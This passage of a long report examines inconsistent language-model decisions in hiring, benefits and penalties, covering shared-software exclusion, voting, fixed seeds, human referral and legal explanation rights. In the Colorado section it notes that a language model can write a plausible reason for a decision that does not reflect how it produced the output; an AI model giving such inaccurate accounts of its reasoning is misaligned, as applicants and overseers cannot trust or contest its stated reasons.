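In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated exclusion in real data. They analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by models from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the models used the results to recommend or reject them. These were not language models, and the same game results always produced the same score, so the study is evidence about shared software, not run-to-run variation.

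Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If ten rejections at that rate were independent, only about 0.016% of people would receive all ten. (This is a rough figure. The study's own baseline allows for positions with different rejection rates, and the observed rate was significantly higher than that too.)

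Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the earlier researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Good recruiters working separately would therefore also tend to reject the same people. In an interview, *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Bana says the study contains no causal evidence.

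The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people apply for far fewer jobs than that. When the simulation limited applicants to models that shared applicants with those they had actually faced, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

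Hedden and Raghavan doubt that shared software excludes more people. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without jobs whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. In a smaller example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. A given candidate is left out in two of the six possible rankings if both firms use the same random ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if each firm uses its own, so the chance is one in three either way.

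Hedden and Raghavan argue that separate algorithms can also leave the same people out year after year, which is a common objection to shared software. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its top choice, so A and C get the jobs. The next year both rankings reverse, and A and C are hired again. B is rejected both years despite ranking second on every list.

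They accept one objection to shared software, that several independent algorithms can together use more information and so find better candidates. A single algorithm that combined them all could do as well or better, though it may not be practical to build.

Their point about numbers is convincing for jobs, but it depends on there being a fixed number of them. Early screening is different because employers can interview more or fewer people, though Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. If a government owes a benefit to everyone who qualifies, each wrongful refusal excludes one more person.

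### How consistent are people?

Before a model took over, Reyes's application would have gone to a recruiter, who might have been inconsistent too. Two recruiters may disagree, as two models may, and one recruiter may decide the same case differently on different days, much as one model may when it is rerun.

Much of the evidence is about disagreement between people. US immigration judges, for example, are known to grant asylum at very different rates. If one judge grants 20% of randomly assigned claims and another grants 60%, they would disagree on at least 40% of cases, and possibly as many as 80%, when given the same ones. Their grant rates don't show whether either judge would decide the same case the same way twice.

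To measure disagreement directly, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees review the same set of about 170 of the 1,678 papers submitted in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers divided the reviewers at random and the more senior area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) compares the results. The last two rows below can be calculated from the others if both committees accepted papers at the same rate.

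| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 22.7% |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 52% | 51% |

Each committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021, far below the usual minimum of 0.667.

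In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official marking rules and reference answer. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. With so few answers, the examiners' true alpha could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.71.

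The gap came almost entirely from one of the three questions. On the other two, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. On the question that caused the gap, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the marking rules don't cover this. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave three such answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none matched the strict examiner.

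The high agreement among the models therefore hid a real question about how to read the rules. With human marking, a candidate's result would depend on who marked the paper, whereas the models would give nearly everyone the lenient reading, which is more consistent and, in this case, more favourable to candidates. If most examiners had been strict, the models might have converged on the strict reading instead, and no candidate would have had the chance of a lenient marker.

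There is less evidence about one person's inconsistency over time. Jain and colleagues cite research in which judges disagreed with their own earlier decisions on similar cases. But similar cases are not identical, and a judge who sees the same case again may remember it. Researchers can run a model on the same case many times with no memory of earlier runs, so its inconsistency is much easier to measure.

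These differences make quick comparisons misleading. In Yagubyan's test, two models departed from their usual verdict in 13.6% of runs, while separate committees at NeurIPS disagreed 23% of the time. The lower figure doesn't show that the models were more consistent, because it measures how often a model disagreed with itself, not how often separate decision-makers disagreed, and the tasks were different too. A fair test would give people and models the same files and compare whole systems, since it makes no difference to Reyes whether a rejection came from a strict recruiter or a lenient one on a bad day.

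### Is "no worse than people" good enough?

Replacing a language model with a less consistent group of recruiters would make applicants' results more random. That is a good argument for keeping the model, but a weak argument against reducing its variation.

A model should usually be compared with an organisation's whole decision process rather than with a single person. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that organisations seldom leave hiring, lending or admissions to one person's judgement. They use rules, defined roles and chances to correct mistakes, partly because individuals are inconsistent. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias. A model that is more consistent than a recruiter may still be worse than the recruiter, the manager who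 checks the shortlist and the complaints office together.

Human inconsistency is also a poor standard of fairness. Jain and colleagues reject it as a substitute for a deliberate lottery, because social prejudice often concentrates bad outcomes on marginalised groups instead of spreading them according to people's claims. A model can also concentrate bad outcomes on one group if its decisions about that group vary more.

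An operator can run the same file through a model twenty times before deciding, which nobody can do with a recruiter. People excuse some human inconsistency because it is hard to detect and avoid. That excuse is weaker for an employer who could have found out for a few cents that Reyes's result was about as likely to go the other way.

### A job, a benefit and a penalty

How much the variation matters depends on what the system is deciding. Reyes's case concerns a scarce job, so someone qualified has to be turned away. Nobody has a right to the job, and other employers are hiring. Choosing randomly between Reyes and Novak, who are equally good candidates, need not be unfair to either, although an open lottery would be better than a hidden one.

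The argument weakens as the gap between candidates grows. If a weaker applicant has a *p* of 0.2, the chance that the system interviews that person and rejects Reyes is 0.42 × 0.2 = 8.4%. If the applicant's *p* is 0.02, the chance falls to 0.8%. The employer should therefore worry less about variation among equally qualified applicants than about interview odds that don't match qualifications, or about several employers relying on the same draw.

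Now suppose the model decides who receives a disability benefit that the law grants to everyone who meets certain conditions. If 1,000 people qualify and each has a *p* of 0.9, the system refuses about 100 of them. It satisfies individual fairness, because equally entitled people had equal chances. But the case for a lottery doesn't apply, because lotteries are for goods that can't go to everyone with a claim, and this benefit can. On Broome's account, as Piller stresses, people's claims ought to be satisfied as well as treated equally. Broome places the duty to satisfy them outside fairness, and Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises him for it. Whether or not that duty is part of fairness, the agency has failed to give about 100 people a benefit it owes them.

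Creel and Hellman's defence of isolated decisions doesn't help the agency either. A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but usually only one office pays the benefit. Governments also often have a legal duty to decide on a rational basis. If the benefit has a fixed number of places, as with some public housing, lotteries become relevant again, but only among people who really qualify.

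Chance is hardest to justify when the decision is a penalty. Suppose a university asks a model to review the evidence against a student accused of cheating, and the model recommends a penalty in 58 of 100 runs. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their case for randomising because a defendant is not competing with anyone. The court has to find out whether the accusation is true and respect the defendant's rights. Creel and Hellman also name criminal justice as an area where people have rights against arbitrary decisions. The same reasoning applies to the university, even though it is not a criminal court, because whether this student cheated doesn't depend on how many others did.

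If the university must be confident of guilt before it punishes anyone, a model that reaches opposite conclusions from the same file gives it little reason to be. A unanimous result would not prove guilt either, because a model can be consistently wrong. And if two students did cheat in the same way, the university should not leave it to chance whether one is expelled and the other only warned, because it can give both the same penalty.

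## Reducing the variation

To avoid sending anyone else two letters like Dana Reyes's, an employer can make the system give the same answer every time it processes the same file, combine several runs, ask the model narrower questions, or pass some files to a person. The first option can cut the flip rate to zero without improving any decisions.

### Making the result repeatable

Setting the temperature to 0 turns off random sampling in models that accept the setting, but rounding can still change the answer between runs. In Yagubyan's test at temperature 0, the most common verdict on one question came up in only half of the runs.

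Fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers, keeps the sampling but makes it repeatable. At the fork in Reyes's file, the program draws a number between 0 and 1, then writes "experienced" if it is below 0.6 and "overqualified" otherwise. With the same seed, it draws the same number on every rerun. Fixing the seed may be better than setting the temperature to 0, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found that models judged less accurately with sampling switched off.

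A fixed seed does not guarantee the same output if the probabilities change. If rounding lowers a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.5998 and the random draw is 0.5999, the model picks a different word. Batch-invariant serving prevents server load from causing such changes, and it has become much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a standard server changed 33 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems. They kept the fast routines but fixed in advance how the software chooses among them. Each token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the deterministic modes of two common serving programs. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time. Customers of a hosted model can use these methods only if the supplier offers them.

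If the employer fixes the seed and the serving method, Reyes's flip rate falls from 49% to zero. A random number still decides between "experienced" and "overqualified", but now every rerun gives the same result. Of 100 applicants with a *p* of 0.58, about 42 are still rejected, and resubmitting the same résumé never helps them. If ten employers share the setup, all ten can reject the same 42 people.

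A fixed seed also lets the operator manipulate the outcome by choosing the seed. Someone who wanted to reject Reyes could try three seeds and would have an 80% chance of getting at least one rejection. The employer should therefore set a rule for choosing seeds before applications open, such as computing each seed from the application number. Using a single seed for everybody is worse, because the program then uses the same random number to pick the first word of its answer about every applicant.

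Repeatability is still useful. An auditor can replay a decision exactly, and nobody gains an extra chance by applying twice under different email addresses.

### Majority votes

With a majority vote of five runs, an applicant gets an interview if at least three runs say yes. The probability of this is

*P* = *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²,

and the chance that a second vote of five gives a different outcome is 2*P*(1 − *P*). At a *p* of 0.8, *P* is 0.942 and the flip rate falls from 32% to 11%. At a *p* of 0.5, *P* is also 0.5, so voting changes nothing.

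For the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, these are the expected numbers of changed outcomes if the employer repeats the whole procedure:

| Runs per vote | 700 near-certain applicants | 200 at 0.2 or 0.8 | 100 at 0.5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 | 64 | 50 | 141 |
| 3 | 2 | 37 | 50 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 22 | 50 | 72 |
| 11 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 55 |

Taking a vote of five runs halves the total number of changes to 72. Of these, 50 are among the applicants at 0.5, whose decisions no number of runs will settle. Reyes's decision is nearly as hard to stabilize. A vote of five lowers Reyes's flip rate only from 49% to 46%, and reaching 10% takes about 100 runs.

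Yagubyan found the same pattern in real verdicts. A single run matched the majority of 50 runs 87% of the time, and it took eleven runs to reach 95% on average. For the less stable half of the questions, it took fifteen runs to reach 90%.

The employer can stop after three runs of a file if they all agree, because two more runs couldn't change the result. About 212 of the 1,000 applicants will have a split after three runs, so the employer needs at most about 3,424 runs instead of 5,000. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If a run reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,500, including its reasoning, it costs 4.2 cents. The 3,424 runs cost about $144, or $72 at the half-price rate for work that can wait.

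### When voting improves accuracy

Voting makes decisions more accurate only if the model is right more often than not on the cases where its answers vary. Suppose two systems are each right 70% of the time. The first is always right about 70% of applicants and always wrong about the rest, so voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. The second has a 70% chance of being right about each applicant on each run, so a majority vote over five runs raises its accuracy to 84%.

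It takes two runs per case to tell these systems apart. Both runs are right for 70% of applicants in the first system and 49% in the second. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses this idea to set upper and lower limits on what any number of extra votes could add to accuracy. The method needs cases with known answers.

The measured gains from combining several runs are mostly small. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the majority of three runs was more accurate than a single run on average, and for two models it was more accurate than the best of the three. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), three votes raised a model's correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven votes did no better overall.

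Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, explain that extra votes can add little because a model tends to repeat its errors. They had a small model compare pairs of answers and measured how strongly its errors were correlated across repeated votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that, for each pair, the model was right on every vote or wrong on every vote. For models of this family, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97, and accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Yang, Hou and Yang recommend reporting the correlation along with the number of votes.

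Combining votes from different models can help more, since *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model caused more disagreement than the prompt or the rating scale. But different models also share errors, and Yang and colleagues' mixed groups of models did worse than they would have if the errors had been independent.

### What voting does to bias

Voting makes the system more consistent, but it also strengthens the model's existing leaning, which can widen the gap caused by a bias. If a different name lowers Reyes's *p* from 0.58 to 0.45, the gap is 13 percentage points with single runs. With votes of five, the chances of an interview are 65% and 41%, a gap of 24 points. With votes of 101, the gap is about 79 points.

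Voting can also shrink a gap if both values of *p* are on the same side of 0.5. If a name lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.75, the applicant's chance of a favorable decision falls by 20 percentage points with single runs and by 10 with votes of five. An employer that introduces voting therefore can't assume that an earlier bias audit still applies.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested repeated queries by having two models predict how real American survey respondents had voted for president. About 85% of the predictions were correct, but the predicted vote share was wrong by 10 points or more for some demographic groups, and taking the majority answer across repeated queries did not reduce these errors. Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42%, but removing race increased the average error across groups by over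 40%.

### Averages and probabilities

If the system gives scores, the employer can average them instead of counting votes. Reyes's ten scores ranged from 64 to 78 and averaged 71.1. With a cutoff of 70, Reyes would pass 60% of the time on a single run drawn from these scores, 68% of the time on a majority vote of five runs, and about 74% of the time on an average of five runs. Averaging does better here because it accounts for how far each score is from the cutoff.

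Averaging is also more vulnerable than voting to a single bad run. If four runs give 74, 73, 76 and 72, and a fifth overlooks a certificate and gives 40, the average is 67 and Reyes fails. A vote would pass Reyes by four to one. The median, here 73, is a reasonable compromise.

The system can also return a probability instead of a verdict. If the employer reads the model's probability of "yes" before the model writes any reasoning, no sampling takes place, but this is a different system from one that reasons first. Reading the probability after the reasoning is little use because by then it is usually close to 0 or 1. Some services don't offer this option. Microsoft notes that reasoning models on its platform don't accept the same settings as other models, so an operator has to check whether it is available.

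Jev, the complaints-audit system that writes no text, is built to return probabilities. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev and a similar system with three language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. Each of the two systems was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. Jev's probabilities were also calibrated on yes-or-no criteria, meaning that when it gave a 70% probability of a yes, the answer was yes about 70% of the time.

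A probability shows the employer which cases are close, but the employer still has to decide what to do with them. With a cutoff at 0.5, Reyes gets an interview at 0.51 and a rejection at 0.49. Because Jev's scores move by about two points between identical requests, a few applicants will still cross the cutoff. Jev can also be confident and wrong. When it was most confident in a wrong answer, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

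### Narrower questions

Reyes's two runs diverged over whether fifteen years in management counts against someone applying for a mid-level job, which the employer had never specified. If the employer states in the instructions that seniority is not a reason to reject, most of that divergence disappears. Unlike fixing a seed or taking a vote, this gives the decision a better basis, because the employer has settled the question for every applicant.

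The same approach works for the rest of the assessment. The employer can replace "Is this applicant suitable?" with questions about whether the résumé shows a network certificate, at least three years of managing IT staff, and experience with cloud software. The model quotes the line that supports each answer, and ordinary software combines the answers. Software should also do any counting, since models often miscount. In Kinsky's test of a résumé scorer, the technical skills score hardly varied, which suggests that this approach helps.

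A long list of requirements can bring the variation back. Suppose an applicant meets all ten requirements and each run recognises each one 95% of the time, independently. The applicant then passes in only 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). A vote of three on the final verdict raises this to 65%. A vote of three on each requirement, using the same three runs, raises it to 93%, because a run that misses one requirement usually recognises the others. The employer should therefore take the vote on each requirement before combining the results.

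Clear criteria can make a model's answers consistent without making them accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gave two small open models a detailed rubric for scoring texts from 0 to 100. The models gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of texts, but their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.28 and 0.34. One model scored texts 23 points too high on average. The nine human raters agreed closely, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap. Both models are several years old, and newer ones may do better, but running any model more times would not reveal this problem.

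A model's verdicts can also depend on incidental details of the rubric's wording. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a test that adds typos and line breaks to the instructions and replaces some words with synonyms. Their statistical model estimates each item's quality separately from the effects of the wording. They accept a judge if its measurements vary by less than 10% across the versions and more than 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences. They treat a substantially rewritten prompt as a new instrument and test it separately.

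### Referring close cases to people

Applicants with a *p* near 0.5 remain close cases after any number of votes, so the employer may want a person to decide them. Five runs of every file show which cases to refer:

| Rule for 1,000 applicants | Files sent to a person | Applicants who get opposite automatic decisions on a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote of five, no referral | 0 | 72 |
| Refer splits of three to two | 116 | 9 |
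| Refer any split | 295 | Fewer than 1 |

The last column leaves out variation among the reviewers. If two reviewers would disagree on 30% of the 295 files, the outcomes of about 90 applicants would depend on which reviewer handled the file. That is more than the 72 applicants whose outcomes would still vary with voting alone. Referral is worthwhile if reviewers can do something the model can't, such as phoning Reyes to ask why a manager wants a mid-level job. Reviewers also need written criteria, and should form a view before they see the model's decision.

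Sending uncertain cases to a second model is cheaper but adds little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with Jev and its competitor as the first stage and inexpensive language models as the second. Even with the best possible thresholds, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The gain was small mainly because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

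Referral can also be more common for some groups than others, just as Cooper and colleagues' ensemble more often left men without a decision. This may burden those groups if referred applicants wait three weeks longer, or benefit them if referral provides the only careful reading in the process.

Bias can keep an applicant's file from reaching a human reviewer. Suppose changing the name on a weaker applicant's file lowers *p* from 0.30 to 0.05. Under the rule that refers any split, the chance of human review falls from 83% to 23%, so the safeguard tends to miss the people who most need it. To catch this, the employer should also send reviewers a random sample of unanimous rejections, and compare groups' referral rates, waiting times and final outcomes.

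### Choosing a remedy and checking it

Two runs of each of 1,000 recent files, and about 50 more of each file that splits, show how many cases are close and whether they lean one way or are true coin flips. After that, a sensible order is:

1. Read the split cases. If the runs disagree about a fact, fix the step that extracts it. If they disagree about what the job requires, have someone decide and write the answer into the criteria. This costs staff time once and adds little to the cost of each run.
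2. If many of the remaining close cases lean one way, and the model is usually right about them, add a vote of three or five. If most are near 0.5, save the money.
3. Match the rule for the remaining splits to the stakes. For interviews, a vote may be enough, with an open lottery between equally good candidates. An agency that owes a benefit to everyone who qualifies should have a person check any split before it refuses someone. For a penalty, one dissenting run should be enough to stop the system from recommending it. A student whom the model would penalise in 58% of runs then gets that recommendation only 0.58⁵, or 7%, of the time, and a person still has to judge the evidence.
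4. Fix the seed and the serving method last, so that auditors can replay decisions.

Staff time usually limits referral more than computing does. At ten minutes a file, 116 referrals take about 19 hours of staff time and 295 take about 49. Running every file five times costs about $210 at the prices above.

To check whether the remedy worked, the employer repeats the entire procedure, including the extraction, the votes and the human review, on fresh files and measures the share of people whose final outcome changes. The repeat has to use new seeds, because a system with a fixed seed would otherwise pass automatically. Some files should have harmless changes, such as extra line breaks. With 1,000 files, a fall in that share from 14% to 7% is far larger than chance would explain, but with 100 files it could easily be due to chance.

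The employer should run the same comparison on cases that people have already judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that correcting a model's bias requires such cases, however many times the model runs. The employer should undo the change if the system now passes over qualified applicants more often or the gap between groups has grown, even if the flip rate has halved.

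## Explaining decisions and handling appeals

Even a much steadier system will sometimes reject a person it would usually accept. Dana Reyes, whose acceptance probability (*p*) is 0.58, may ask the employer for an explanation and another decision if rejected. Several laws give people a right to one or both, but the provisions below don't mention decisions that depend partly on chance, so working out what an employer owes Reyes takes some interpretation.

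### The European right to an explanation

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that contradicted it by showing very good credit, and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

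The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm must provide the explanation even if its system is complicated.

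An employer therefore couldn't answer Reyes by forwarding pages of the model's reasoning or by replying that nobody fully understands language models. A list of the job criteria probably wouldn't be enough either. The employer ran a model once, with sampling switched on, and accepted the result. An explanation that leaves this out hardly describes the procedure the employer used. This extends the judges' ruling to a new situation, though, because they were not considering a system with random outcomes.

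The ruling also requires the firm to explain any difference between the profile that lost CK her contract and the result it sent her. CK's two results apparently came from different calculations, but Reyes's two letters came from the same one, so the true explanation in Reyes's case is that the runs differed by chance.

For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender using a fixed formula can do this easily, for example by writing, "With two more years at your address, you would have passed." The employer can't make such a definite statement about Reyes's management experience, because cutting it from fifteen years to five raises *p* from 0.58 to 0.78, which still leaves a 22% chance of rejection. It has to describe the change in odds instead, as in the letter drafted earlier.

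CK also wanted to check that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed giving her a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year. The Court of Justice held that if a firm believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Rerunning Reyes's own file reveals nothing about other applicants, so it avoids part of this problem.

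This right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an employer may argue that it doesn't apply if a recruiter made the final choice. It can also be slow to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to get the explanation.

### The AI Act and its delay

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For Reyes, the explanation of the system's role should arguably include the fact that the employer relied on a single run.

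It is uncertain whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, the new date is December 2, 2027. The Omnibus doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

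However, the postponed part includes Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, so the text supports two readings. An employer can argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. Reyes could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the Omnibus leaves in force.

Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.) A company that buys a résumé screener in 2026 might therefore owe Reyes no explanation under Article 86 even in 2029. That could depend on whether replacing the language model inside the screener counts as a significant design change. Until these questions are settled, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

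### Notices in Colorado

In the United States, a Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public services. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company has to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and tell the person how to find out more, including the tool's version number.

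The person can then ask to correct wrong data, and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. If the system recorded Reyes's fifteen years of management as five, Reyes could probably demand a correction, but only after learning of the mistake. Reyes couldn't make the employer correct a score of 69 by showing that most runs give a higher one.

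Running the model again would not count as human review. The statute requires review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". A manager who reruns the model and approves whatever it outputs would not meet this requirement, nor would one whose software offers no way to change a score.

Colorado's attorney general has to add detailed rules. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require companies to give specific principal reasons for a decision. A reference to internal standards would not be enough. If a score was among the principal reasons, the company would have to disclose it. The draft gives the example of a tenant with a risk score of 82 out of 100.

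Both requirements are written as if there were one score and one set of reasons, but Reyes's ten runs gave scores from 64 to 78. "Your score was 69" is true of the run that the employer used, but it could still violate the draft's ban on misleading notices because it suggests more precision than the system has. The employer could comply more safely by giving the score together with the range from repeated runs.

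The law firm Fisher Phillips warns in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that employers couldn't use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor can't produce the principal reasons for an individual output. This requirement would be a serious obstacle for some older kinds of model, but a language model meets it too easily because it can always write a plausible reason, whether or not that reason reflects how it produced the output.

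The department revised the draft on October 6, so these details may change. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the revised version still goes beyond the statute and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the starting date had not changed as of late November, and California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day.

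Reyes could not sue under the Colorado law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. But after the company x.AI challenged the state's earlier AI law, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The order also covers the replacement law. Mills reported in October that enforcement was still suspended (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

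### Notices when a lender says no

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, these must be the principal reasons, and a lender can't merely state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Colorado law lets a lender use the notice it sends under federal law instead of sending a second one, but only if that notice also meets the state's requirements.

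A traditional credit scorecard gives fixed points for each fact about an applicant. The principal reasons for a refusal are the facts that lost the applicant the most points, and they stay the same however often the lender repeats the calculation. Suppose a lender instead uses a language model that refuses the same borrower in 42 runs out of 100. The stated reason might be a short employment history in one run and a high level of debt in another, so a borrower who spends a year paying off debt may be changing something that had little effect on the decision.

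### Scores that nobody could reproduce

People who want to contest a score need a way to check it. A federal court in Texas considered this in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers partly on scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its software secret. Teachers couldn't recompute their own scores, and neither could their expert witness, who had far more access to the code than they did.

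The district did not check the scores either. It also told teachers that it couldn't easily correct a mistake, because each score depended on the others and recalculating might change them all. An employer that ranks applicants has a similar problem, since moving Reyes up the list moves someone else down.

The judge held that the teachers' claim could go to trial because, without a way to verify their scores, they might not have had the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before a public body takes away someone's job. The company could keep its trade secrets, but then the district might have to stop using the scores for dismissals. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. The court never made a final ruling on whether the district had violated the teachers' rights.

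The constitutional argument could help someone if a government agency stops their disability benefit, but it would not help Reyes, who is applying to a private company. A language model's decision may be even harder to check than the teachers' scores were. SAS could presumably repeat its calculation, but an agency that saves only a model's decision may be unable to reproduce it, because the result also depended on random draws and perhaps on how busy the server was.

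An appeal requires a reproducible decision, but the claimant also has to know whether the facts in the file were right and how often the system would have decided differently.

### A rerun is a second draw

The easiest way to handle an appeal is to run the applicant's file through the model again. If the seed and the serving method are fixed, this produces the same rejection, so the appeal achieves nothing. Otherwise, the applicant gets another random draw, which can reverse the decision even if nobody has found a mistake in it.

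The probability of at least one acceptance in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which rises quickly:

| *p* | One run | Two runs | Three runs | Five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.58 | 58% | 82% | 93% | 99% |

An applicant whom the system rejects four times out of five has a 67% chance of being accepted at least once in five tries. With unlimited reruns, almost everyone who kept asking would eventually be accepted.

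Allowing rejected applicants even one rerun increases wrong acceptances, because the rerun can only change a rejection to an acceptance. Take 100 qualified applicants with a *p* of 0.8 and 100 unqualified ones with a *p* of 0.2. At first the system wrongly rejects 20 of the qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 20 of the unqualified ones. If everyone rejected gets one rerun, it wrongly rejects only 4 qualified applicants but wrongly accepts 36 unqualified ones, so the total is still 40 mistakes. An agency that owes people a benefit may prefer the second set of mistakes, but an employer with a fixed number of interviews would give some of them to weaker candidates.

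### When one group appeals more often

People don't all appeal at the same rate. Someone with a lawyer, spare time or confidence in the language may be more likely to try. Let *a* be the share of a group's rejected members who appeal, each by one rerun. The group's final acceptance rate is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *p*.

Suppose two groups both have a *p* of 0.5. If every rejected member of one group appeals, that group's final acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 75%. If only a fifth of the other group's rejected members appeal, that group's rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 55%. The rates differ by 20 percentage points even though the model treated both groups identically. The lower rate is 73% of the higher one, so the process would fail the four-fifths rule.

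Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives a general formula for the gap:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in appeal rates).

The first part is half the flip rate, so unequal appeals create a larger gap when the system is less consistent. For the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, half the average flip rate is about 7%. If two groups had that mix of cases and appealed at the same unequal rates as above, the gap would be 5.6 points. An audit of the model alone would not find this gap, because it arises after the model's first decision.

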